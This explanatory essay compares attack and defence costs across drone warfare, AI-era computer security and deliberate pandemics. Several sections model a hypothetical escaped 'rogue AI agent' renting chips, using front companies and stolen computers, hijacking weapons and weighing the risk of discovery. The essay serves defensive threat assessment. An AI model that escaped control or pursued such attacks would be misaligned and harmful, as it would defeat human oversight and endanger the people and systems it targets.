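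But Ukraine did not fire a Patriot at every drone. It shot many down with heavy machine guns and sent others off course with false navigation signals. The CSIS team did not have enough detail to calculate a true cost-exchange ratio, so it estimated what Russia paid for each target it hit. Fewer than 10% of the drones got through, so Russia needed about ten of them, or $350,000, for each hit. Its most cost-effective missile cost around $1 million per hit. Better defenses raise the attacker's cost per hit, even if each shot costs more than the drone it is fired at. If only 5% of the drones had got through, Russia would have paid about $700,000 per hit.

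The price of a Shahed is uncertain. Published estimates run from $20,000 to $80,000, which would put the ratio for a $3 million interceptor between 38 and 150. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) argues that Iran may pay far less. An academic in Tehran passed on a figure equivalent to about $4,000. As a check, the article finds that a tractor costs about five times as much to make in the United States as a similar one in Iran. The American copy of the Shahed costs $35,000, so the same proportion gives $7,000 for the original and a ratio of about 430. The article does not verify the academic's figure, and one pair of tractors is weak evidence about drones, but the usual estimates do not come from a breakdown of Iranian costs either.

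The Gulf states faced the same problem in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, Iran sent drones and missiles against targets across the region. Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* reproduces cost estimates by Kelly Grieco, an air power expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. She estimated that Iran had spent $11–27 million on 541 drones and that the United Arab Emirates had spent $253–759 million to shoot down 506 of them. She put the ratio at about $20 to $28 spent by the UAE for each dollar Iran spent on drones.

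That range pairs low estimates with low and high with high. If Iran's drones were expensive and the UAE's interceptors cheap, the ratio would be about nine, and about 69 in the opposite case. Grieco also gave a figure of at least ten for medium-range interceptors, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site citing the *Financial Times*.

The drones had the worst ratio, but the UAE spent more on stopping ballistic missiles. Iran fired 165 of them, worth $165–330 million. If the UAE fired two Patriot interceptors at each of the 152 it stopped, as Grieco assumes, the interceptors cost $1.2–1.52 billion. That is only about five to seven times what the missiles were worth, but at least one and a half times what the UAE spent on stopping the drones.

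### How rich the defender has to be

A defender can afford an unfavorable ratio if it is rich enough. Suppose the attacker has a yearly budget *A* and each attack costs it *p*, so that it can launch *A*/*p* attacks. Each one costs the defender *c* × *p* to stop, and stopping all of them costs:

(*A*/*p*) × *c* × *p* = *c* × *A*

If the defender's budget is *B* times the attacker's, it has *B* × *A* to spend. It can therefore keep paying as long as

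*B* > *c*

A defender with 100 times the attacker's budget can sustain a cost-exchange ratio of 28 or 86, but not 430. A defender that can spend only 5% of its budget on defense needs 560 times the attacker's budget to sustain a ratio of 28.

Decoys make the condition harder to meet. If half the drones in a raid are $5,000 decoys and the rest are $35,000 Shaheds, the average price is $20,000. A defender that can't tell them apart and fires a $3 million interceptor at each faces a cost ratio of 150 instead of 86. Russia often launches decoys beside its Shaheds, and the CSIS data did not separate the two.

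### Running out of interceptors with money left

The condition *B* > *c* treats money as if it turned into interceptors at once, but factories limit how many a defender can buy. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 PAC-3 interceptors in 2025, according to The News, or about 52 a month to be shared among all the countries that use them. The Russian drone factory at Alabuga was making between 18,540 and 24,460 drones a year, according to figures in Phenomenal World, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a month. That one factory was producing 30 to 40 drones for each new PAC-3 in the world.

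Suppose a defender has 1,000 interceptors in store, receives 52 more each month, and faces 1,000 drones a month. If it fires one interceptor at each drone, its stock shrinks by 948 a month and runs out in a little over a month. More generally, a stock of *S* lasts

*S* / (*n* − *m*) months

where *n* is the number the defender fires each month and *m* is the number it receives.

The same defender could easily pass the financial test, even though it has no interceptors left by the sixth week. At $4 million each, 1,000 interceptors a month cost $48 billion a year, about 5% of the US military budget, which Fortune (2026) describes as almost $1 trillion. The drones cost the attacker $420 million a year, so the cost-exchange ratio is 114. The defender's budget is about 2,400 times the attacker's, which is more than 20 times what the test requires.

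Ukraine has had too few interceptors to stop Russia's faster missiles. New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions from September through November. Independent researchers estimated that Russia launched 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles over 83 days of that period, so about 92% got through. President Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month. The Pentagon was holding up about 60 more, including some that European countries had paid for. Firing two at each incoming missile would have required about 240 a month, more than four times what Lockheed Martin was producing in 2025.

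Manufacturers are trying to catch up. In July 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year, $58.62 billion US government award for the current Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, which costs roughly $4–5 million. *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the company plans to triple capacity by 2030. Three times the 2025 output would be about 155 a month, or one for every ten to thirteen drones at Alabuga's production rate. *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production* (Giangreco, 2026) reports that demand still far exceeded supply in September. Lockheed Martin has also announced a cheaper version for European buyers (Aviation Week, *Lockheed Martin Announces Lower-Cost Patriot Interceptor*), but the lower price will help only if manufacturers can make enough of them.

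Tom Karako, who directs the Missile Defense Project at CSIS, made this point to Fox News: "Capacity is even more important than cheap."

### What the interceptor protects

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Army air defense officer Peter Mitchell argues that defenders should compare an interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents, instead of making the usual comparison with the cost of the weapon it destroys. A $4 million Patriot interceptor or a $9 million ship-launched SM-3 is cheap compared with a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew. Mitchell's main example is the night in October 2024 when Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. No cheap weapon can stop such missiles, and if 10% had reached Israeli cities, 20 warheads of 750 kilograms each would have exploded there.

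His rule is easy to put into numbers. A shot is worth taking if

chance of a hit × chance the interceptor prevents it × loss from a hit > price of the interceptor

Suppose a drone has a 10% chance of hitting and sinking a $2.5 billion destroyer, and a $4 million interceptor would stop the drone nine times in ten. Firing the interceptor prevents an expected loss of $225 million. If the same drone were certain to destroy a $2 million warehouse, firing would prevent an expected loss of only $1.8 million, which is less than the interceptor's price, so the defender should not fire.

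Wes Rumbaugh had earlier made a related point in CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, which discussed the US Navy's use of $2 million missiles against Houthi drones that news reports priced at $2,000. The missiles were protecting shipping lanes that carried about 10% of the world's seaborne trade. Cheaper weapons can also add risk. When the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its rapid-fire gun on a cruise missile, the ammunition cost very little, but the missile came within a mile of a ship worth about $2 billion. Costlow notes that the United States buys $13 billion aircraft carriers even though an enemy could presumably sink one with something much cheaper. He thinks critics apply Nitze's test to hardly anything except missile defense.

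The ratio also leaves out attacks that defenses deter. Mitchell says that enemies don't send bombers over American bases because air defenses would shoot them down, and counting the interceptors fired doesn't measure this benefit.

These arguments show that a single expensive shot can be sensible, but the defender may still be unable to keep shooting. Saving a $20 million factory does not put $4 million in the defense budget for the next interceptor. When interceptors are scarce, the defender should weigh each shot against what that interceptor could protect later. A navy with ten interceptors that expects ten ballistic missiles tomorrow should not use one on a drone today unless the drone threatens something just as valuable as the missiles do. Mitchell mentions that Israel let some of the less dangerous missiles through to conserve its interceptors.

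Rumbaugh combines the two views. He accepts that the United States could not go on intercepting every Houthi missile forever, but says that interceptors give it time to end the threat by other means. By this reasoning, a bad ratio is tolerable if the supply of interceptors lasts until those other means work. Mitchell also wants cheaper weapons to use against drones, but he objects to applying the cost-exchange ratio to ballistic missile defense, where no cheap substitute exists.

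### Four measures of one raid

Writers often switch between four measures without saying so. The Iranian drone attack on the UAE shows how much these measures can differ. The table uses the middle of Grieco's ranges, $35,000 for a drone and $1 million for shooting one down, and treats the 541 drones as a single raid. On those assumptions, Iran spent $18.9 million and the UAE spent $506 million.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
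|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | One $4 million Patriot interceptor against one $35,000 drone | 114 to one |
| Cost per kill | $506 million for 506 drones destroyed | $1 million each, or 29 times the price of a drone |
| Cost against damage prevented | $506 million against $1.265 billion | 40 cents per dollar of damage |
| Share of budget | $506 million of $1 trillion for the defender, $18.9 million of $10 billion for the attacker | 0.05% against 0.19% |

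A comparison of unit costs leaves out misses, second shots and the cheaper weapons that defenders may have used instead. Cost per kill includes all of these, and here it is much lower because Grieco did not assume a Patriot for every drone. It can also be higher than unit cost, since a defender that fires two $4 million interceptors at each drone and misses one drone in ten pays about $8.9 million per kill.

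The damage figure is based on the assumptions that half of the 506 drones would have hit something and that each hit would have cost $5 million. At $1 million per hit, the UAE would have paid $2 for every dollar of damage it prevented. The break-even point is $2 million per hit, which is well below the value of a refinery or an airport terminal but above that of many ordinary buildings.

The budgets, also illustrative, are those of a defender as rich as the US military and an attacker with a hundredth as much. Measured by the share of budget spent, the attacker is under more strain, even though the defender pays 27 times as much. The defender's share is always *c*/*B* times the attacker's, so this measure is the endurance condition in another form. One raid is a poor test of endurance, however. If the attacker repeated it every two days for a year, the attacker would use up about a third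 of its budget and the defender about 9% of its own.

Actual US spending was of this order. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* cites estimates from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, of $31–41 billion for the whole campaign against Iran, including offensive operations. That is 3–4% of a $1 trillion budget. The United States was in no danger of running out of money, but some of its weapons stocks are slow to rebuild. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, it used about 14% of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. JINSA, a Washington research group, estimated that replacing the interceptors used would take three to eight years.

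### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

Defenders can also change the ratio. Ukraine linked drone-detecting microphones, mobile gun crews and jamming through a shared map on a tablet. It also used light aircraft, including an An-28 utility plane with a machine gun. American and allied fighter jets began using the APKWS, an unguided rocket fitted with a laser-guidance kit. The complete rocket costs about $35,000, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS*, while an AMRAAM air-to-air missile costs about $1 million. Using the rocket against a Shahed brings the ratio down to about one.

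Interceptor drones lower the cost-exchange ratio much further. A spokesman for Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian group that makes one called the Sting, told Fox News that it could cost as little as $1,400 and was 90% effective, up from about 70% the previous fall. At that rate, each kill takes an average of 1.1 interceptors and costs about $1,560. The ratio against a $35,000 Shahed is about 0.04, so the attacker pays 22 times as much as the defender. The defender would still spend less than the attacker if a Shahed cost only $4,000. These are the maker's figures, and they leave out the radars and crews, but the true cost per kill would have to be more than 20 times higher to exceed the price of a $35,000 Shahed.

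Ukraine took more than three years to use interceptor drones on a large scale against Russian drones. Russia was launching Shaheds in September 2022. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine proved its interceptors in combat in 2025 and used them on a large scale only in 2026. By May 2026, they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types, and Russian attacks then declined noticeably.

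Russia responded with jet-powered drones, which are harder to catch. It launched around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the change. Ukraine then had to refine new interceptors, start mass production and build the infrastructure to use them, while still fighting the older drones.

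By late November, Ukraine was shooting down 77% of the jet drones and stopping 91% of the others (Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Russia launched more than 1,900 drones that week, or about 273 a day, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026). Jet drones made up nearly 60% of the launches but almost 80% of the drones that got through. In early December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80% of jet drones and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

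Cheap defenses have other limits. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Ukraine lacks enough trained pilots for fast interceptor drones, and that engineers have not yet automated the final approach at scale. Jamming does not work against drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable. Laser shots are expected to cost under $5 each, but an American laser vehicle gave disappointing results in Middle East trials. None of these weapons can replace a Patriot against a ballistic missile, so Ukraine could achieve a favorable cost-exchange ratio against ordinary Shaheds in the same months that nearly every ballistic missile got through.

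### What changes when the attacker is a rogue AI agent

A rogue AI agent could afford few drones at first. The $2.5 million a year that a newly escaped agent might pay to rent its chips would buy only 71 Shaheds at $35,000 each, about as many as Russia launched every six hours in late November. The agent would also need explosives, launch sites and people to handle them. Iran can build Shaheds cheaply because it already makes 35,000 tractors and more than a million cars a year, and an agent without factories has no such industry to convert.

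Cutting off a rogue agent's supplies might only partly work. CSIS cites a study that traced more than 80% of the critical circuit boards and guidance systems in Shaheds to Western suppliers, often through other firms that evaded sanctions. An agent could set up front companies to do the same. It could also try to take control of weapons built by others. It would then pay only for the break-in, perhaps a few thousand dollars for a drone worth millions, but it could steal only the drones it could reach.

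An agent that attacks through software needs no factory, because it can copy a program as often as its computers allow. If it runs on stolen computers, an extra attack may cost it almost nothing. Dividing the defender's cost by a number that close to zero gives a huge cost-exchange ratio even when the defender spends little, so the ratio stops being informative. The defender's total cost, which is the number of attacks multiplied by the cost of stopping each one, is more useful. Ten thousand attacks a day at $100 each would cost defenders $365 million a year, which is a burden for a company but trivial for the world economy. Computing time and the risk of discovery are what limit the agent in this case, so defenders should measure how much computing time each attack uses and how much it adds to the risk of discovery.

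Software defenders can copy a repair as easily as the agent copies an attack, so they do not have to wait for a factory to build interceptors. But the agent may also adapt faster than Russia, which had to build its jet drones before it could use them. An agent might rewrite its attack in an afternoon. A defense that takes three years to become cheap would be of little use against it unless the defenders had developed that defense beforehand.

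Nitze's test also loses part of its purpose against a rogue AI agent. He wanted a favorable ratio to persuade the Soviet Union to stop building missiles, and Costlow points out that this assumes an opponent who knows the ratio and has other uses for the money. An agent whose only goal is to defeat its opponents might use all its resources at a ratio that would discourage a government. A small agent, however, is more like China in McNamara's memorandum than like the Soviet Union. Defenders with 5,000 times its resources can tolerate a ratio of several hundred while it stays small, but if its resources grew to a fiftieth of theirs, they could not sustain a ratio above 50.

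## What attack and defense cost in computer security

A rogue AI agent would probably attack through software first, since it already runs on computers and could use stolen money, passwords and servers to grow. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that the world would spend $213 billion on computer security in 2025, about 85,000 times the $2.5 million a year that a newly escaped agent might pay to rent its chips. Defenders could therefore afford a very bad cost-exchange ratio if the money went where the agent attacked.

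### What each side pays for

Each side has several costs, and AI has changed some of them much more than others.

| Side | Cost | Effect of AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Finding flaws | Much cheaper |
| Defender | Checking reports of flaws | Far more reports, and people still do much of the checking |
| Defender | Writing a repair | Faster, but AI-written repairs are unreliable |
| Defender | Testing and installing it | Still slow |
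| Defender | Downtime when a repair goes wrong | Probably higher, because companies are rushing |
| Attacker | Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack | Much cheaper |
| Attacker | Failed attempts | Cheaper |
| Attacker | Losing access when defenders notice | Little change |

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report what it cost to find flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They used Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. A thousand searches cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen lesser findings. The search that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which search would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure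 of what the flaw cost to find.

An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic did this with a known Linux flaw in under a day for less than $2,000. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study in which human specialists took about three weeks on average.

Of an attacker's costs, AI has reduced the cost of being discovered the least. When defenders notice an attack, they can repair the flaw, and the attacker may lose every target that shared it. Suppose an agent pays $20,000 for a flaw and each use has a 10% chance of exposing it. The agent gets ten uses on average, at $2,000 each. If better monitoring raises the chance to 50%, the agent gets two uses on average, at $10,000 each. A rogue agent might also lose the computers it was running on, which could matter more to it than the money.

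### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

Most of the defender's work begins after someone finds a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the Mythos Preview model had found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that about 91% were real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to developers, who had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

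The number of repairs is low partly because many developers had only just received the reports and Anthropic could not see every repair. It is also consistent with what developers say about their workload. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. He says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) that each report takes hours or days to assess, while the repair is usually quick. He also quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

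AI can probably reduce that cost too. Carlini and colleagues had a second AI agent review each report before a person saw it. Experts then checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Repairs may be harder to automate. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with the co-author of a study whose main result was that half of the AI-written repairs didn't work.

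Installing an update can cost far more than all the earlier steps. Suppose a developer spends $20,000 to find and repair a flaw, and 100,000 organizations each spend $200 of staff time testing and installing the update. The total is about $20 million, so making the search free would save at most 0.1%. If an attacker paid $20,000 for the same flaw, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 1,000 in the attacker's favor. But developers usually repair many flaws in one update. If the update repairs 100, each flaw's share of the installation cost is $200,000 and the ratio falls to about 11.

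Microsoft repaired a record 622 flaws in its July monthly update, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026). In November it repaired more than 1,200, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Large updates save labor, but they give each organization more changes to test at once.

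Installing updates quickly matters more now that attackers work faster. Suppose a developer announces a flaw and releases the fix on the same day. If an attacker needs three weeks to build an attack, a company that takes two weeks to install the fix is safe. If the attacker needs one day, the company is exposed for 13 days. Attackers may also start before the announcement, because AI agents can work out a flaw from public clues such as changes to a project's code (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). Canonical, which publishes a popular version of Linux, has responded by moving to a two-week update cycle (Slashdot, *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs*, 2026).

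Installing updates quickly can itself cause outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) links a string of outages at US banks, airlines and government agencies in November 2026 to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. The evidence is mixed. *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) reports that US flights stopped after workers replacing old copper cables overloaded an aging system, which has little to do with security flaws. Some experts told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages.

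A company deciding whether to test a security update before installing it has to weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of a break-in during the delay. Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million outage, and a week of testing would remove that risk. If the chance of a $10 million break-in during that week is 0.5%, testing saves $100,000 on average and costs $50,000, so the company should test. If faster attackers raise the chance of a break-in to 3%, testing costs $300,000 on average, and the company should install the update at once. Attackers can therefore impose costs even on companies they never break into, because those companies risk outages when they skip testing.

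Bank of America hired about 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws that AI had found, according to Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*. Its chief executive put the cost for the third quarter at "a couple hundred million dollars plus". Neely (2026), in *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt*, points out that this figure also includes work against money laundering, and that the bank may be clearing a backlog it will not face again.

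Defenders can repair some software flaws less urgently than others. The Straits Times reports that researchers and companies had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, and a tireless agent might try many flaws that human criminals ignore. Repairing flaws also leaves attackers other ways in. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites two industry reports in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% and 33% of cases. In most of the others, they used routes such as stolen passwords and deceptive emails.

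### False reports and the thousandfold claim

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) write that attacking costs "three orders of magnitude" less than defending, or about a thousandth as much. The figure comes from *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2025), which measured something much narrower than computer security in general, so it isn't strong evidence that attackers have the advantage overall.

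That study looked at AI tools that read fault reports and write repairs automatically. The researchers generated fake reports to mislead such a tool. Each fake cost about $0.0003 to write, and running the tool on it cost $0.87, almost 3,000 times as much. The comparison leaves out whatever else an attacker would have to spend to gain from a fake report, and it covers only one kind of defense.

Even so, the ratio could matter to a project that let the tool accept reports from anyone. A million fake reports would cost an attacker $300 and the project $870,000. The best filter in the study caught 47% of the fakes at a cost of about $0.003 a report. Screening all million would cost about $2,700 and cut the repair bill to roughly $460,000. Accepting reports only from known contributors would save far more, but the project would miss some genuine warnings.

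Bad reports also use up the time of people who are harder to replace than computing power. According to Happe and colleagues, about 15% of the security reports sent to curl were historically valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5% as people submitted plausible nonsense written by AI. Developers then had to read 20 reports to find a real flaw, instead of about seven. If each report took two hours, the time needed to find one rose from about 13 hours to 40.

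Curl stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026. By October, Stenberg was seeing few invented flaws, but the number of reports remained high. Many repeated earlier reports or described real faults that were not security problems. He says these more careful reports take longer to assess than the invented ones did. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) notes that many open-source projects have little money to pay for this extra work.

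### Twenty-three matches between AI agents

Few experiments measure attack and defense under the same conditions. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practice computer security. Each match had two teams, each with one AI agent to attack and another to defend, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The teams received identical computers with security flaws and had 15 minutes to break into the other team's machine while protecting their own. A team lost points if its services stopped working.

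The table gives the results for the 46 teams.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the other team's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It repaired a flaw and all services kept running | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did much better than attackers if repairing one flaw counts as success. That is a low standard, because an attacker could still get in before the repair or through another flaw. Under the two stricter standards, Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but with only 46 teams they could easily have missed a real difference.

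Keeping services running was a large part of the difficulty. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws. In eight of the other 11, neither side captured any of the files that earned attack points, and the team whose services had worked better won.

The 15-minute limit makes the results hard to apply to a rogue agent. A real agent could search quietly for flaws for months, and an owner could search for years before releasing a program. The defending agents had administrator passwords, while the attackers started with only a network address. The defenders didn't have to get a manager's approval or install a fix on thousands of machines, and a failed attack had no lasting consequences. Two of the researchers, including Balassone, work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. The experiment is evidence against the idea that AI always favors attackers, but it provides little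 evidence about long campaigns or newer models.

### Where the defenders' money does not reach

Real organizations often fail in ways that a short match cannot reproduce. The lagging organizations that Murphy and Stone describe may leave a known flaw unfixed for months. In the British survey they cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity. Only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

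In 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, although victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and the world could easily afford to install it, but the owners of the vulnerable machines had not done so.

The credit agency Equifax had a security executive, a technical staff and regular audits. In March 2017 it received a warning about a software flaw and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in that May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. More money would have helped only if Equifax had used it to find that application. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to keep a better inventory of its systems and automate its patching, but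 it had finished neither.

Average spending can hide how little most companies spend on security. Suppose ten large companies spend $10 million each and 990 small ones spend $10,000 each. The average is about $110,000, but an agent with $20,000 can outspend any of the small companies two to one. Murphy and Stone think fear of arrest has helped protect such companies, but a rogue agent cannot go to prison. Companies also have too little reason to spend more, because customers and other outsiders bear much of the harm from data leaks.

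### What defenders can do that attackers cannot

The owner of a program can search its code for flaws before releasing it, while an attacker must usually wait for the release and then find something the owner missed. Owners can also change the code directly, which makes repairs much faster. Anthropic reports that companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Volunteers and other outside developers had repaired only 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, counting minor ones (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

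One repair can also protect every user. Firefox's developers made 423 security repairs in April 2026, compared with an average of about 21 a month in 2025, according to Happe and colleagues. A browser that updates itself can deliver these repairs to people who know nothing about security. An agent that has spent resources developing an attack on one of the repaired flaws then loses most of its targets within days. This advantage is much weaker for old business software, which each company may have altered and must test separately.

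Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. They compare AI with fuzzers, which are programs that feed other software random input to make it fail. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. There is some evidence that the backlog of old flaws is shrinking. Hendrix and Faler note that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that the number of AI-prompted repairs had peaked. Microsoft's total for the same month suggests that other developers still had many flaws to fix.

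### Software with mathematical proofs

Defenders can avoid some of this searching by proving that a program has no flaws of certain kinds. In formal verification, people write an exact description of what a program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code matches it. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls which programs may use the computer's memory and devices. Researchers in Australia completed its main proof in 2009. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker will not find a place where the verified code departs from its description, no matter how long they search.

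The assumptions leave several openings. The description could be wrong or incomplete. The proofs hold only if the processor works correctly, and only for particular processors and settings. They do not rule out every way of learning secrets from how long an operation takes. They also do not cover the programs that run on seL4, although seL4 can stop a faulty program from interfering with others. For example, a bank's payment program could still send money to a thief who had an employee's password.

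Carlini and colleagues found a similar gap in a program written in a language designed to prevent common memory errors. Such languages let programmers turn off the protection where a program must deal directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places.

Proofs have also taken a lot of labor. The seL4 kernel had about 9,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, the business application in Contrast Security's example, which has 1.8 million lines, would need 4,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce that labor, and Murphy and Stone accept that some well-equipped companies may soon verify their software. But most organizations depend on old programs that have no exact specification. Before proving their software correct, they would have to replace those programs or work out what the programs are supposed to do.

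## What it costs to release a pandemic pathogen and to respond to one

Defenders can copy a software fix, but they have to manufacture and distribute vaccines, masks and tests, while the disease replicates at no cost. Writers on security therefore often treat a deliberate pandemic as the extreme case of cheap attack and expensive defense. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that biology favors attackers because a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster and the disease spreads faster than defenders can develop cures. If they are right, the Conversion premise could fail even for defenders with 100,000 times the agent's resources.

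### What COVID-19 cost

The best-known estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States is in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. They put the total at about 90% of a year's national output, but they were writing in October 2020 and had to guess how the pandemic would go. The Institute for Progress repeated the exercise 18 months later with better data, in *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022).

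| Kind of loss | Cutler and Summers, 2020 | Institute for Progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | $1.3–2.4 trillion |
| Early deaths | $4.4 trillion | $3.3–6.5 trillion |
| Long-term illness | $2.6 trillion | $0.8–2.9 trillion |
| Poorer mental health | $1.6 trillion | $2.3–6.3 trillion |
| Lost schooling | Not counted | $0.8–1.7 trillion |
| Real cost of relief programs | Not counted | $1.0–1.9 trillion |
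| Total | $16.1 trillion | About $10–22 trillion |

The middle of the newer range is also about $16 trillion, partly by coincidence. The economy recovered much faster than Cutler and Summers expected, but more people died and more became depressed or anxious.

More than half of each total is the dollar value assigned to lost health and lives. Cutler and Summers, for example, expected 625,000 deaths and valued each at $7 million, which comes to about $4.4 trillion. That is a reasonable way to decide how much prevention is worth, but nobody paid that sum, so it cannot be compared directly with a defense budget.

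The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) global estimates are narrower, covering lost output but not the value of lives. In July 2021, the IMF put the world's lost output for 2020–24 at $15 trillion (Derhally 2021, *Swift action prevented Covid-induced recession from being three times worse, IMF says*). By April 2022, the estimate had fallen to $13.8 trillion (Agarwal, Farrar and colleagues 2022, *A Global Strategy to Manage the Long-Term Risks of COVID-19*). VoxEU's *Pandemic divergence* estimates that the deaths registered by the time it was published, valued at $5 million each, add a loss equal to 16.9% of a year's world output, and that school closures would cost pupils $10 trillion in lifetime earnings.

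### Damage is not the same as spending on the response

Governments also spent $16 trillion on fiscal support during the pandemic, according to IMF figures in GCC Business News. Adding this to the $15 trillion of lost output would overstate the pandemic's cost, because most of the support moved money from future taxpayers to people who needed it at the time, which doesn't use up goods or labor. Of the $4.2 trillion that the United States had spent on relief by April 2022, the Institute for Progress counted $3.8 trillion as transfers of this kind. The support also prevented damage. The IMF thought the 2020 recession could have been three times worse without it.

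Spending to fight the virus itself was far smaller. Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and buy vaccines, had a budget of roughly $18 billion by late 2020. Cutler and Summers estimated that a year of mass testing and contact tracing would cost about $100 billion.

Whatever an attack costs, dividing $16 trillion by it gives a cost ratio almost 900 times as large as dividing $18 billion by it. The larger ratio compares the attacker's spending with the damage from an attack that got through. The $18 billion vaccine budget is closer to the right figure for a cost-exchange ratio, though the vaccines arrived too late to defeat COVID-19 and only reduced the harm.

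The anthrax letters of 2001 are a smaller example of the same confusion between damage and response costs. The letters, mailed to news organizations and congressional offices, killed five people and made 17 others ill. Cleaning and testing buildings cost $320 million, according to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today*, and medical care cost about $177 million. The response therefore cost roughly $500 million, or $23 million for each person who died or fell ill. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the Postal Service also expected to lose $2 billion in revenue that year because people were sending less mail. That loss is damage, and adding it to the response cost would make the estimate five times as high.

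Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak could not grow beyond the people the letters had exposed. The response was still expensive, partly because nobody knew at first where the contamination was. The largest part of the medical bill came from people who sought treatment without any sign that they had been exposed. Fear can therefore make an attack expensive to respond to even when the disease does not spread.

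### Growth the attacker does not pay for

An attacker who releases a contagious disease pays only for the first cases, because infected people then spread it to others. Suppose an outbreak starts with ten cases and doubles every three days. After 60 days it has doubled 20 times and grown about a million-fold, to roughly 10 million cases. If defenders discover it on day 45 rather than day 60, it has doubled five fewer times, so they face about 330,000 cases, or 1/32 as many.

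The cost of stopping an outbreak can double every three days until somebody acts, while the attacker's spending stays the same. By contrast, shooting down a $35,000 drone costs about the same on any day. A single cost-exchange ratio for pandemics therefore means little unless it specifies when the response starts.

Outbreaks slow as people become immune or avoid one another, so the arithmetic describes only the early stage, when defenders have the best chance of containing the disease.

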